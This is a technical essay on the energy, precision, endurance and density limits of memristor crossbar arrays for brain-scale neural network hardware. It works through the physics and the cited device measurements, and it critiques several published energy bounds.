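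Digital energy grows more slowly with precision. The energy to read a digital weight is proportional to its number of bits, and the energy to multiply it grows somewhat faster. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that analog crossbars are better at low to moderate precision and that digital circuits are probably better for calculations that need high floating-point precision. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020) adds that analog arrays have a built-in limit on signal-to-noise ratio, whereas digital designers can raise it as far as they want by adding bits. Higher analog precision also requires the converter at the foot of each column to resolve more levels, and *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) notes that the converter's energy can also quadruple with each bit.

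### Charging the wires

Every wire and memristor also acts as a small capacitor, which the circuit must charge before it can read the memristor. This takes roughly CV² of energy, where C is the capacitance and V is the voltage. For a memristor 20 nanometers on a side with 5 nanometers of insulator, Agarwal and colleagues calculate a capacitance of 18 attofarads (18 × 10^-18 farads). Charging it takes 0.7 attojoules at 0.2 volts and 18 attojoules at 1 volt.

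In a 1,000-device column with only positive terms, the noise floor at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 is 0.17 aJ per device. Charging takes more energy than that unless the voltage is below about 0.1 volts, so Agarwal and colleagues expect charging rather than noise to set the limit in most such crossbars. With terms of mixed sign, the noise floor is 1,000 times higher, and charging would exceed it only at about 3 volts. Wire capacitance has little effect on this comparison. Gross and colleagues estimate it at about 70 femtofarads for a column of 4,608 cells made with 22-nanometer technology, or 15 attofarads per cell.

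Charging the wires matters more when comparing a crossbar with ordinary digital memory, which can read only one row at a time. Suppose a memory has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, with 18 attofarads per cell and a 1-volt supply. Each column wire passes 1,000 cells, so charging it takes 18 femtojoules. Reading one row requires charging all 1,000 columns, so reading all 1,000 rows takes 18 nanojoules. A crossbar charges its 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns once each, which takes 0.036 nanojoules, or 500 times less.

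In general, the digital energy grows as N³ and the crossbar's as N², so the crossbar's advantage grows in proportion to N. The advantage grows the same way over a digital memory made of memristors, because it comes from reading all the rows together. The advantage is larger if each weight takes up several digital cells, as an 8-bit weight does.

In practice, the memristors also give off heat, which reduces the crossbar's energy advantage over the digital array. At 4 femtojoules each, a million memristors add 4 nanojoules, about 100 times the energy needed to charge the crossbar. The advantage then falls from a factor of 500 to between 4 and 5 for one-bit weights, or about 36 for 8-bit weights, before counting the energy used by the digital arithmetic. Keeping the full factor of 500 would require memristors with conductances far below 0.1 microsiemens, or much shorter reads.

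Digital designers can also shorten their wires by splitting a memory into small blocks and putting a multiplier and an adder beside each one. Agarwal and colleagues reply that even the simplest arithmetic circuit takes up a lot of area, which limits how small the blocks can be. If the arithmetic circuits sit farther away, the wires leading to them use up the energy saved. This is a fair reply, but it means a realistic comparison should use the size of those blocks for N, not the size of the largest crossbar anyone could build.

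A larger crossbar need not give off more heat per column if its devices conduct less. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (Bacvanski, You and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a crossbar that retrieves stored patterns. It shows that if the total conductance on each row and column stays fixed, the energy grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, even though the number of weights grows much faster. In a crossbar ten times as wide, each device would have about a tenth of the conductance. The noise floor allows this if all the terms being summed are positive. If their signs are mixed, each read would have to last ten times as long to keep the same precision, which would cancel the saving. The paper's circuit stores only non-negative weights, so it is closer to the all-positive case than most networks would be.

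### Conductances in recent devices

Published devices vary widely in read energy. The table assumes the same 0.2-volt, 10-nanosecond read for each. The last column gives the time needed to reach the 0.17 fJ floor if every device in an array column had the conductance shown.

| Device | Conductance | Energy in 10 ns | Time to reach 0.17 fJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filament memristors, He and colleagues | 2.55 to 650 µS | 1 to 260 fJ | under 2 ns |
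| Memristor array simulated by Gross and colleagues | 0.57 to 39.3 µS | 0.2 to 16 fJ | 0.1 to 7 ns |
| Electrochemical cell, Gross and colleagues | 1 nS to 1.6 µS | 0.4 aJ to 0.6 fJ | 3 ns to 4 µs |
| Interface-switching cell, Bakhit and colleagues | 2.5 to 140 nS | 1 to 56 aJ | 30 ns to 1.7 µs |

The first row comes from a memristor chip used to decode radio signals in *Analog neural network–based wireless receiver* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its devices have about 255 conductance states. Near the top of their conductance range, a single 10-nanosecond read uses more than six times the 40 fJ allowance. Thermal noise is not an obstacle for such devices, and a designer could save energy by shortening the read or using only the lower states.

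Bakhit and colleagues' cell has the opposite problem, too little current to read quickly. They measured about 0.09 to 5 nanoamperes at −0.5 volts. In 10 nanoseconds, the smaller current delivers about six electrons and the larger about 300. Random arrivals make such counts vary by roughly their square root, so a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 requires about 10,000 electrons. The same reasoning underlies the claim that an 8-bit analog multiplication needs about 100,000 charge carriers. Collecting 10,000 electrons would take 0.3 microseconds at the larger current and 18 at the smaller. In their own measurements, they spaced the stored levels 20 pulses apart because noise could make closer levels overlap.

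These cells are also very large, at 25 to 100 micrometers across, and their resistance rises as they shrink. If the current fell in proportion to area, a cell 100 nanometers across would carry 250,000 times less current than one 50 micrometers across. The 0.3-microsecond read would then take about 80 milliseconds, which is slow even compared with neurons. That may be too pessimistic, since the measured rise in resistance was weaker in the more conductive state. Still, any estimate that scales the current down with area should also account for how long the read will take.

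The electrochemical cell built by Gross and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories is the most promising of the four for low-energy reads. It isn't strictly a memristor, because a separate heated electrode writes the value while two other terminals read it. The circuit can therefore read at up to 2 volts without disturbing the stored value. The current stayed nearly proportional to voltage for conductances from about 10 picosiemens to 100 microsiemens.

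Gross and colleagues also estimate the energy of a 2,304 × 2,304 array of these cells, shrunk to 22-nanometer technology. The cells they made were 2 micrometers across or larger. With an average conductance of 32 nanosiemens, 1-volt inputs and a read of about 11 nanoseconds, the array uses 3.9 nanojoules, or about 0.7 fJ per signed weight. The array accounts for roughly half of the estimated total energy, and converters account for most of the rest. The energy per weight is close to the thermal floor for an 8-bit signed result, which is 0.5 to 1.1 fJ per device depending on the bandwidth assumed. The comparison is loose because their circuit senses voltages rather than currents, but it suggests that lower conductances would save little more energy without a loss of precision.

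In existing arrays, thermal noise is often a smaller problem than wire resistance and inaccurate writing. Cai, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing Intrinsic Noise in Memristor Hopfield Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization*, reported that the errors in their crossbars could come mainly from wire resistance combined with highly conductive cells, and from small errors in setting the memristors. In their simulations, only crossbars up to about 100 × 100 gave exact whole-number results for dense matrices, so a 1,000-row column may not reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 however long the read lasts.

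### Is a crossbar close to the physical limit?

In a theorem, Trejo Pizzo claims that a crossbar multiplies a vector by a stored matrix with the least energy and delay that physics allows, to within a constant factor that depends on the converters and the read margin. According to the same theorem, a machine that moves its weights can never reach this bound.

The read margin accounts for a large part of that factor. Trejo Pizzo's typical read, at 50 microsiemens, 0.2 volts and 10 nanoseconds, uses 20 fJ. That is 18 times the 8-bit floor for mixed signs and about 120 times the floor at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. The six-standard-deviation margin multiplies the energy by 36, which is enough to explain the 18-fold gap at 8 bits.

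The converters' energy is harder to dismiss as a constant factor. Trejo Pizzo says elsewhere in the paper that the converters dominate the system's energy, and calculates that a column of 256 eight-bit weights needs a 16-bit converter. Doubling the number of rows adds another bit. If each bit quadruples the converter's energy, doubling the rows doubles the converter energy per weight.

The bound itself has problems. It adds up the energy needed to resolve every weight separately, although a crossbar has to resolve only the sum. When the terms have mixed signs, this makes no difference at equal precision, because Agarwal and colleagues' formula gives the same energy per device. When all the terms are positive, the bound overstates the minimum by a factor of N, so a crossbar could in principle use less energy than the bound allows. The printed formula also divides by the target signal-to-noise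 ratio, which would mean that a more precise answer takes less energy.

Even with a corrected bound, the theorem would not distinguish crossbars from conventional processors. The energy a processor spends moving weights is also proportional to the number of weights, so at a fixed precision it is also within a constant factor of the minimum. The size of that constant matters, and it is larger for the processor. Fetching an 8-bit weight from HBM3e memory takes about 28 picojoules, roughly 1,400 times the energy of Trejo Pizzo's 20-femtojoule read. If 100 requests share the fetch, the ratio drops to 14, not counting the processor's arithmetic or the crossbar's converters.

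## The energy needed to write a memristor

Writing a weight usually takes more energy than reading it, because the write pulse has to move atoms or trapped charge inside the device. How much writing adds to a machine's power use depends on how often the weights change. A machine that only runs a trained network, which is called inference, writes its weights once and may then read them for years, while a machine that is learning keeps changing them.

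Suppose a write takes 6 picojoules, which is plausible for a filament device. The middle target reads each weight five times a second at 4 femtojoules per read, or 20 femtojoules per second, so after five minutes the reads have used as much energy as the write. Loading all 10^14 weights would take 600 joules. Even if each weight needed a dozen pulses to reach the right value, the total would be about 7,200 joules, or two watt-hours. News stories about new memristors often quote their switching energy, but it has almost no effect on the energy used for inference unless the machine has too few memristors to hold its network and must keep rewriting them.

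### Current, voltage and pulse length

The energy of one write pulse is

**E = current × voltage × pulse length**

so a very small current can still use a lot of energy if the pulse is long. The lowest figure that Agarwal and colleagues cite, 6 femtojoules, comes from *High performance ultra-low energy RRAM with good retention and endurance* (2010). (RRAM, or resistive random-access memory, is the industry's name for memory made of such cells.) The cell passes 0.1 microamperes at 3 volts for 20 nanoseconds. At the other extreme, Agarwal and colleagues cite a cell that needs more than 100 nanojoules, over ten million times as much.

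Typical filament devices lie between these. *Self-compliance RRAM characteristics using a novel W/TaOx/TiN structure* lists tantalum oxide cells operating at roughly 50 to 150 microamperes. Lower currents are difficult to achieve. Prakash, Jana and Maikap (2013), in *TaOx-based resistive switching memories*, judge the behavior of such cells acceptable at 80 microamperes but worse at 10. The filament row in the table below uses 80 microamperes and assumes a 1.5-volt, 50-nanosecond pulse. The table also includes a low-power cell from Cheng, Chin and Yeh (2010), in *Novel ultra-low power RRAM with good endurance and retention*, and a silicon cell from Lu and Chen (2018), in *A Si-memristor electronically and uniformly switched by a constant voltage*.

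| Device | Current | Voltage | Pulse length | Energy | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 fJ oxide cell | 0.1 µA | 3 V | 20 ns | 6 fJ | 2 million |
| Silicon cell, Lu and Chen | 1 µA | 1 V | 10 ns | 10 fJ | 3 million |
| Low-power cell, Cheng and colleagues | 3.5 µA | 1.1 V | 50 ns | 190 fJ | 60 million |
| Typical filament device | 80 µA | 1.5 V | 50 ns | 6 pJ | 2 billion |
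| Cambridge interface-switching cell | 0.09 to 5 nA | 0.5 V | 1 ms | 45 fJ to 2.5 pJ | 15 to 800 million |

The last column compares the energy of each pulse with Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature, 3 × 10^-21 joules. Most of the gap comes from the electrons that flow through the device during the pulse. In the 6-femtojoule cell, a current of 0.1 microamperes for 20 nanoseconds carries about 12,500 electrons. Each drops through 3 volts and releases about 170 times Landauer's minimum as heat, so together they account for the full factor of two million. The filament device passes some 25 million electrons. Little of this energy goes into the stored state, although the heat helps with writing because atoms move more easily in a hot filament.

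The 6-femtojoule cell kept its state for 10,000 seconds (just under three hours) at 125 °C. Cheng and colleagues' cell uses about 30 times as much energy but has a projected retention of ten years at 85 °C. The two cells use different materials and their makers tested them differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The Cambridge device

The University of Cambridge's *New computer chip material inspired by the human brain* reports that its 2026 device has a switching current about a million times lower than that of some oxide memristors. The current is 16,000 to 900,000 times lower than that of the 80-microampere filament device. However, the pulse is 20,000 times longer, at 1 millisecond instead of 50 nanoseconds, so each pulse uses only 2 to 130 times less energy.

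One pulse fully switches the 6-femtojoule cell, whereas Bakhit and colleagues needed about 6,000 pulses to cover the Cambridge device's whole conductance range. Their stored levels are 20 pulses apart, so moving a weight by one level takes 20 milliseconds and 0.9 to 50 picojoules. Crossing the full range takes at least six seconds and, if the current rises steadily, about 8 nanojoules.

Even these figures are probably too low. Bakhit and colleagues calculated the energy from currents measured at −0.5 volts, but their write pulses were 1 volt, which at least doubles the energy. The cell also acts partly as a diode, conducting about 155 times better in one direction than the other. The pulses that strengthen a weight go in the direction that conducts well, so they could use far more energy than the paper's estimate.

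Bakhit and colleagues explain that the "hundreds of levels" reported for the device describe how finely pulses can adjust the cell's conductance, not how many separate values it can hold. They followed some intermediate levels for hundreds of seconds. The fully on and fully off states lasted up to 5 × 10^5 seconds, or nearly six days.

Manufacturing is the more immediate problem because the process needs about 700 °C, which is hotter than standard chip production tolerates. The group has not yet put the devices on a chip. The university's estimate that brain-inspired computing could cut energy use by as much as 70% applies to any crossbar, because it is for storing and processing data in the same place.

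Slow writing is less of a drawback in a machine that runs at the brain's pace. If each of 10^14 weights received one pulse per second, there would be ample time for a millisecond pulse. At the published energies, writing would use 4.5 to 250 watts in total.

### The voltage-time dilemma

A useful memory has to hold its state for years and still change it in nanoseconds. If an atom must cross an energy barrier to change the state, the average time before heat alone carries it across is

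**τ = τ₀ · exp(E_a / kT)**

where E_a is the height of the barrier and τ₀ is roughly the time of one atomic vibration, about 10^-13 seconds. At room temperature, a state that lasts ten years needs a barrier of about 1.3 electronvolts. Switching in 10 nanoseconds requires a barrier of only 0.3. Retention is very sensitive to the height: an extra 0.2 electronvolts turns one day into ten years.

Engineers call this conflict the voltage-time dilemma. According to a calculation cited in *Resistance switching devices based on amorphous insulator-metal thin films* (2014), one kind of thin-film device cannot both retain data for ten years and switch with pulses of at most 100 nanoseconds and 1 volt. Filament devices get around the problem because the write pulse both lowers the barrier and heats the filament, and the switching time depends exponentially on both effects.

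Böttger, von Witzleben and colleagues (2020), in *Picosecond Multilevel Resistive Switching in Tantalum Oxide Thin Films*, measured this over 15 orders of magnitude, from 250 picoseconds to 10^5 seconds. Below 1.4 volts, their results follow

**t = 1.19 × 10^-13 s · exp(11.2 / (V − 0.162))**

with V in volts. The table applies the formula. Its last column assumes a resistance of 1,200 ohms, the lowest that the group counted as fully off.

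| Pulse voltage | Time to switch | Energy used before switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 V | 29 s | 6 mJ |
| 0.7 V | 0.13 ms | 53 nJ |
| 1.0 V | 76 ns | 63 pJ |
| 1.4 V | 1 ns | 1.6 pJ |

By the same formula, a steady 0.39 volts would take ten years to switch the cell, while 1.15 volts would take 10 nanoseconds. Tripling the voltage shortens the switching time by a factor of about 3 × 10^16, and this steep dependence is why a 0.2-volt read barely disturbs the weight.

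The last column shows that raising the voltage reduces the write energy. Power grows with the square of the voltage, but the switching time falls much faster. A memristor that switches slowly wastes more energy because electrons keep flowing through it before the atoms move. Landauer's minimum, by contrast, is easiest to approach by working very slowly. The cells that Böttger and colleagues tested were at least 300 square micrometers in area and had unusually low resistance, so the trend is more useful than the individual energies.

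Designers can't raise the voltage indefinitely. *Intrinsic RESET speed limit of valence change memories* (von Witzleben, Wiefels and colleagues, 2021) timed the opposite step, which returns the cell to high resistance, at between 50 nanoseconds and 50 picoseconds. Higher voltages made this step faster up to a threshold, above which the cells no longer reset. Speed itself is not the obstacle, since *Picosecond Time-Scale Resistive Switching Monitored in Real-Time* (2022) recorded a cell that began switching to low resistance 31 picoseconds after the pulse began and finished 45 picoseconds later.

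Lu and Chen's silicon cell stores data by trapping electrons at soft spots in a disordered film, rather than by moving atoms. The atoms around a trapped electron do shift slightly, which holds it in place, so the barrier can be low during the write and higher afterwards. The cell switched at about 1 volt whether the pulse lasted 10 nanoseconds or 100 microseconds. Lu and Chen calculate that writing a cell 100 nanometers on a side would take only 0.025 femtojoules, about 9,000 times Landauer's minimum, but they scaled this figure down from a cell 2 micrometers across. A pressure of a few megapascals also switched some cells with no voltage applied, so stress inside a chip's packaging might erase stored weights.

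### Faster writes and wear

Repeated writing wears a device out. The review *Resistive Random Access Memory (RRAM)* defines endurance as the number of times a cell can switch between high and low resistance while the two states remain clearly distinguishable. It also shows that larger hafnium oxide cells last longer, which is a drawback for dense arrays because they need small cells.

Heat and strong electric fields speed up switching, but they also speed up damage. Strukov (2015), in *Endurance*, treats both as atoms crossing barriers, with a height U_S for switching and a greater height U_F for permanent failure. Dividing the average time to failure by the time to switch gives approximately

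**endurance = (t / t₀)^(U_F/U_S − 1)**

where t is the write time and t₀ is about 10^-11 seconds. With barriers of 1 and 2 electronvolts, a cell written in 100 nanoseconds survives about 10,000 writes, and one written in 1 nanosecond survives only 100. If the failure barrier is 3 electronvolts, the same change in speed cuts endurance from 10^8 to 10^4.

The model has only partial experimental support, mainly from the breakdown of aluminum oxide films. Strukov also points out an opposing mechanism in filament devices. Weak, slow pulses may let atoms move sideways out of the filament, so a stronger pulse could sometimes cause less wear.

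In a table of oxide devices by Wong (2013), of Stanford University, measured endurance ranges from 10^5 to 10^12 cycles. The two cells with the lowest currents, about 50 nanoamperes and 200 picoamperes, both have the lowest endurance, 10^5 cycles. The Cambridge device fits this pattern, with a demonstrated endurance of 5 × 10^4 cycles. Nobody has shown that low current causes the poor endurance, and researchers may have stopped testing these cells sooner. Still, an estimate should not combine the lowest write energy from one device with the highest endurance from another.

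### What more programming energy buys

A stronger write can also make information last longer. El-Geresy, Papavassiliou and Gündüz (2025), in *Energy-Constrained Information Storage on Memristive Devices in the Presence of Resistive Drift*, derive a simple formula for the cost of lowering a cell's resistance from R₀ to R:

**E = A · ln(R₀ / R)**

where A is a constant that depends on the device. The derivation assumes that a steady current raises the conductance in proportion to time. The heat given off at each moment is the current squared times the resistance, so it falls as the resistance falls, and adding it up gives the logarithm. Each halving of the resistance then costs the same energy.

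*Energy-Information Trade-off in Self-Directed Channel Memristors* (El-Geresy, Hajtó and colleagues, 2025) fitted this formula to commercial memristors with an active layer of germanium selenide. The experiments used 2-millisecond pulses at 12 voltages from 0.5 to 1.6 volts, with a 100-kilohm resistor in series. That circuit can deliver at most about 13 nanojoules to the memristor in one pulse, which is some four trillion times Landauer's minimum, mainly because the pulse is so long.

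The group then set a cell to nine starting resistances and tracked each for an hour. The resistance drifted toward an equilibrium of about 7 to 10 megohms, gradually erasing the stored value. They trained a neural network on these nine records to predict how a cell would drift, and used it to calculate how much information could be recovered after 10, 50 and 100 minutes. More programming energy allowed more information to survive, up to a limit. The limit was lower after longer delays, and reaching it took more energy.

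These curves are based on only nine records, and the longest delay exceeds the hour of measurements. The general result is still useful, because a machine that learns can save energy by writing a weight weakly if it will change again in a minute.

### Learning at brain scale

A crossbar can update all its weights together. Many learning rules change the weight in row i and column j by the product of a row signal and a column signal. Agarwal and colleagues describe doing this by setting the length of each row's pulse and the height of each column's pulse, so that every memristor receives both at once. This saves energy on charging the wires, just as reading all the rows together does. The memristors themselves still use the energy of one write times the number of devices.

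Learning usually requires only small weight changes. Agarwal and colleagues assume that changing a weight by 1% takes 1% of the energy of a full write, or 60 attojoules for the 6-femtojoule cell. A machine that changed 10^14 weights once a second at 60 attojoules each would use 6 milliwatts for writing. With 6-picojoule pulses it would use 600 watts. The 1% assumption is optimistic for filament devices, which often switch abruptly after a delay, so a pulse that ends too soon uses energy without changing the weight.

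Small changes must also be predictable. *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator* (Falcone, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal device for learning as one whose conductance rises and falls in equal steps under identical pulses, without a check after each one. IBM's hafnium oxide devices don't do this perfectly. In simulations based on their measured behavior, a learning method designed to tolerate uneven steps came close to the accuracy of ordinary software.

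*Estimation of Energy-dissipation Lower-bounds for Neuromorphic Learning-in-memory* (Chen, Ahsan and colleagues, 2025) projects from the trend among large AI models that training a model with 10^15 weights would take 10^28 FLOPs and 10^17 joules, or about 28 terawatt-hours. That is 10 picojoules per operation, which is reasonable because training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 4, based on the 24 megawatts for 100 days and 5 × 10^25 FLOPs that Falcone and colleagues cite.

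They then ask how little energy an ideal memory would need. An ordinary memory has a high barrier from the start, so every update pays for long retention, although training will soon overwrite the value. In "learning in memory", the barrier starts low and rises as the weights settle. The energy is approximately

**E = operations × kT/δ × s**

where δ is the precision of the final weights and s is a factor that depends on how quickly the updates slow down. With δ at 2^-16, or 16 bits, kT/δ is 0.27 femtojoules per operation, about 90,000 times Landauer's minimum. The totals range from 5.8 × 10^11 to 2.7 × 10^12 joules. That is 37,000 to 170,000 times less than the projected 10^17, somewhat short of the roughly six orders of magnitude that Chen and colleagues mention in their discussion.

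The bound depends heavily on the chosen precision, and at 8 bits it would be 256 times lower. At a precision of 1%, kT/δ is 0.4 attojoules, so Agarwal and colleagues' 60-attojoule update would be about 150 times above it. Chen and colleagues also assume that the designer knows in advance how each barrier should rise, and that the energy used to adjust the barriers can be recovered. They don't propose a device that would come close to the bound.

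A more serious problem is that the calculation counts every FLOP as a change to a weight, when most operations in training are multiplications that only read the weights. A conventional run changes each weight once per batch of data, typically 10^5 to 10^6 times in all. The calculation assumes 10^13 changes per weight (10^28 operations spread over 10^15 weights), so it overstates the energy for writing by a factor of at least ten million. It also leaves out the energy for reading.

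The figure of 10^28 operations is also weak. Chen and colleagues find that computation grew with the square of model size among smaller models and in proportion to it among larger ones, and they assume that the second trend continues. Their comparison includes GShard and the Switch Transformer, which use only a small part of their weights for each token and so need unusually little computation for their size. At the usual six operations per weight per token, 10^28 operations would train a model with 10^15 weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens, fewer than some far smaller models have already used. At 20 tokens per weight, a common guideline for language models, training would take about 10^32 operations. But a brain running at 10^15 operations per second performs only about 10^24 in 30 years. Because plausible assumptions give anywhere from 10^24 to 10^32 operations, the projected 10^17 joules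 is a poor guide to how much energy brain-scale learning must use.

### How long a device survives continual learning

Endurance may limit a learning machine before energy does. A memristor's lifetime in seconds is its endurance divided by its updates per second. The last column below assumes that each update causes 1% of the wear of a full cycle.

| Endurance | One full cycle per second | Five full cycles per second | One 1% update per second |
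|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^4 (Cambridge device) | 14 hours | 3 hours | 58 days |
| 10^6 (6 fJ oxide cell) | 12 days | 2 days | 3 years |
| 10^9 (tantalum oxide filament cell) | 32 years | 6 years | 3,200 years |

The five-cycle column corresponds to changing a weight every time the middle target uses it. Strukov's model supports the assumption in the last column, because it predicts that a pulse 1% as long would do 1% of the damage, but endurance tests normally measure full cycles. The Cambridge group applied about 40,000 small pulses to its cells without a serious loss of performance. This is limited evidence, because at one pulse per second those pulses would cover only 11 hours of learning.

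Conventional training wears the devices much less. A cell that survives 10^6 cycles could last through a run of 10^5 to 10^6 updates, even if every update causes full wear. For continual learning, a machine could add up 100 changes in ordinary digital memory and write only their sum, which would extend the cells' lifetime from 12 days to about three years. It would then need a second memory with an entry for each of its 10^14 weights, and energy to move data between the two.

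## How densely memristors can be packed

A crossbar needs at least one memristor for every weight, so the size of a brain-scale machine depends on how many memristors fit on a square millimeter of chip. The memristor itself can be extremely small, but the wires that reach it and the parts that keep current out of the wrong cells usually take up far more room.

### The smallest flat cell

If every wire in a flat crossbar has width F and every gap is also F, the pattern repeats every 2F in both directions. Each memristor then occupies a square with sides of 2F:

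**Cell area = 2F × 2F = 4F²**

The formula also works for thin wires with wide gaps, because the half-pitch F depends only on the distance between the wires' centers. The number of weights follows from the cell area:

**Weights per unit of area = layers / (memristors per weight × cell area)**

*Memristor Crossbars with 4.5 Terabits-per-Inch-Square Density and 2 nm Dimension* (Pi, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports a crossbar built from platinum wires 2 nanometers wide with a half-pitch of 6 nanometers. Each cell measures 12 by 12 nanometers, or 144 square nanometers, so a square millimeter would hold about 6.9 billion cells. At one bit per cell, a square inch (645 square millimeters) would hold the 4.5 terabits given in the title.

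The memristor covers less than 3% of its cell, and most of the rest is insulation between the wires. The group also made wires 1.5 nanometers wide at a half-pitch of 3.5 nanometers. That spacing would allow 20 billion cells per square millimeter, but the crossbar used the wider spacing.

Each of these memristors had only two states, with resistances of 0.14 and 63.6 gigaohms, so it could store only one bit. The middle target assumes 5 bits per synapse, so each weight would need at least five memristors, which reduces the density to about 1.4 billion weights per square millimeter.

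### What the 2-nanometer crossbar showed

The figure of 7 billion is extrapolated from a very small array. The microscope image of the crossbar shows three wires crossing three others. The team reports in *How we made crossbar arrays of the smallest memristors* that every memristor in the demonstration arrays switched. The switching current was 46 nanoamperes, about 1,700 times lower than the filament device's 80 microamperes. Pi and colleagues did not report any multiplication with the array or any conductances between on and off. They found that the devices wore out sooner than larger ones, perhaps because oxygen can more easily break up such a thin conducting channel.

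Reading these cells would be slow but use little energy. At 1.5 volts, a cell in its on state passes about 11 nanoamperes, or about 670 electrons in 10 nanoseconds. Collecting the 10,000 electrons needed for a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 would take about 150 nanoseconds and 2.4 femtojoules, well within the middle target's limit of 40 femtojoules.

Manufacturing is a bigger obstacle. The group deposited a thin metal film on the side wall of a trench, added copper contacts and a layer of insulation, and repeated the process for each wire. They then polished the surface to expose the edges of the films and bonded two such chips face to face. A crossbar with 1,000 rows would need 1,000 rounds of deposition on each chip.

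The method does solve the problem of high resistance in thin wires, because it makes them very tall. A wire's resistance falls as its cross-section grows, and extra height takes up no chip area. Wires 3 micrometers tall had 65 ohms of resistance per micrometer of length, or 0.8 ohms per cell. Wires 1 micrometer tall averaged 470 ohms per micrometer, or 5.6 ohms per cell. By comparison, *Resistive Neural Hardware Accelerators* (2021) gives about 92 ohms, presumably per cell, as the expected resistance of crossbar wires at a feature size of 5 nanometers.

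Tall wires increase the read energy because neighboring wires form a capacitor that has to be charged. With 8 nanometers of alumina between wires 3 micrometers tall, the capacitance is roughly 0.36 femtofarads per cell, about 20 times what Agarwal and colleagues calculated for an ordinary cell. Charging it to 1.5 volts takes 0.8 femtojoules, which adds a third to the read energy.

### Voltage lost along a row

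Wire resistance matters because every memristor in a row draws its current through the same wire. Chen and Indiveri (2024), in *Scaling Effects of Transistor Leakage Current and IR Drop on 1T1R Memory*, estimate 2.5 ohms of wire per cell for 22-nanometer technology. Suppose a row has 64 memristors of 100 kilohms each and a circuit applies 0.2 volts at one end:

1. Each memristor draws 2 microamperes, so 128 microamperes enter the row.
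2. The first stretch of wire carries all 128 microamperes, the next carries 126, and the last carries 2. The average is 65.
3. The whole wire has a resistance of 64 × 2.5 = 160 ohms, so the voltage falls by 65 microamperes × 160 ohms, or 10.4 millivolts.

The last memristor therefore receives about 5% less voltage than the first, and its weight counts for 5% less than it should. The column wires cause a similar error.

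A row four times as long has four times the current and four times the wire resistance, so the same arithmetic gives a loss 16 times as large, or 82%. The real loss would be about 48%, because memristors that receive less voltage also draw less current. While the loss is small, it is approximately

**Fraction of voltage lost = n² × r / (2R)**

where n is the number of memristors in the row, r is the wire resistance per cell and R is the resistance of each memristor. Rearranging this for a loss of 5% gives the largest usable array:

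| Memristor resistance | Longest row | Memristors in a square array |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilohms | 63 | 4,000 |
| 1 megohm | 200 | 40,000 |
| 10 megohms | 630 | 400,000 |
| 100 megohms | 2,000 | 4 million |

Ten times the resistance allows ten times as many memristors in the array. Pi and colleagues' memristors, at 0.14 gigaohms, could work in rows of 1,600 to 4,200, depending on the height of the wires. Row length, like read energy, depends on the average resistance across the stored weights, so a trained network can often use longer rows than it could if all its memristors had the lowest resistance.

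Shrinking ordinary wires makes the problem worse. If the feature size F halves, each stretch of wire is half as long but has a quarter of the cross-section, so its resistance at least doubles. Denser crossbars therefore need either memristors with higher resistance or shorter rows, and shorter rows require more converters for the same number of weights.

In simulations from *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026), the usable width of an array depended on the device. Widening the array from 64 to 1,024 cells cut the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 20 decibels, or at least tenfold, for both filament cells and ferroelectric tunnel junctions. The ferroelectric junctions still worked well at a width of 256, but the filament cells had to stay at 64 to keep the ratio above 20 decibels.

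Designers can correct part of the error. *Implementation of Multilayer Perceptron Network with Highly Uniform Passive Memristive Crossbar Circuits* (2017) reports a worst-case loss of about 7% on one line during inference, and suggests raising each memristor's conductance to compensate. *Emerging Nonvolatile Memories for Machine Learning* (2023) lists wider wires, smaller arrays and more resistive devices as other remedies, but says that more resistive devices are sometimes less stable.

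### Leakage, transistors and selectors

Current can also reach a column through cells the circuit is not reading. Suppose a circuit reads the cell where row 1 meets column 1 and leaves row 2 and column 2 unconnected. Current can also flow from row 1 down to column 2, back up to row 2, and down to column 1. If the three cells on this detour have 10 kilohms each and the cell being read has 1 megohm, the detour carries 33 times as much current as that cell.

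During a multiplication, this detour carries almost no current because the circuit sets the voltage of every row and holds every column at zero. The detour matters when the circuit writes or checks a weight. A common precaution is to hold all the other wires at half the write voltage, as Bridarolli, Zucchelli and colleagues (2025) do in *3-D Vertical Resistive Switching Random Access Memory (3D-VRRAM) With Multilevel Programming*. The chosen cell then receives the full voltage, and the other cells in its row and column receive half.

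When one cell in a 1,000 × 1,000 array is written with the half-voltage scheme, the 1,998 other cells in its row and column receive half the write voltage. If all these cells obey Ohm's law and have the same resistance, each of the others draws a quarter of the power of the cell being written, so together they waste about 500 times the energy of the write itself. At 6 picojoules per write, loading 10^14 weights one at a time would take about 83 watt-hours, compared with 0.17 watt-hours without this waste. That is acceptable for a machine that loads its weights once, but not for one that keeps rewriting them this way as it learns.

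A transistor beside each memristor can cut off unwanted cells, but it takes up most of the space. Zhao, Wang and colleagues at Peking University report in *高密度阻变存储器研究进展*, a review of high-density resistive memory, that cells with a transistor rarely get below 8F². The transistor has to be wide enough to supply the write current, especially for breaking the filament. A typical cell made with 28-nanometer technology takes 0.045 square micrometers, or about 57F² if F is 28 nanometers. About 22 million fit on a square millimeter, roughly 1/300 of the density Pi and colleagues reached. Sharing one transistor among ten memristors cuts the area per memristor to about 0.01 square micrometers, but lets current leak between the cells that share it.

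Transistors also leak slightly when switched off, which limits how high the memristors' resistance can be. Chen and Indiveri calculate a leak of about 40 picoamperes per transistor at 0.2 volts. A column of 1,000 leaks 40 nanoamperes, twice the current through a single 10-megohm memristor. They conclude that the best on-state resistance is between 20 and 150 kilohms. This seems to contradict the table above, but their model reads one cell at a time, with every other transistor in the column switched off. In a multiplication, most of the transistors can be on, so higher resistances are still attractive for computing, although they make it harder to check each write.

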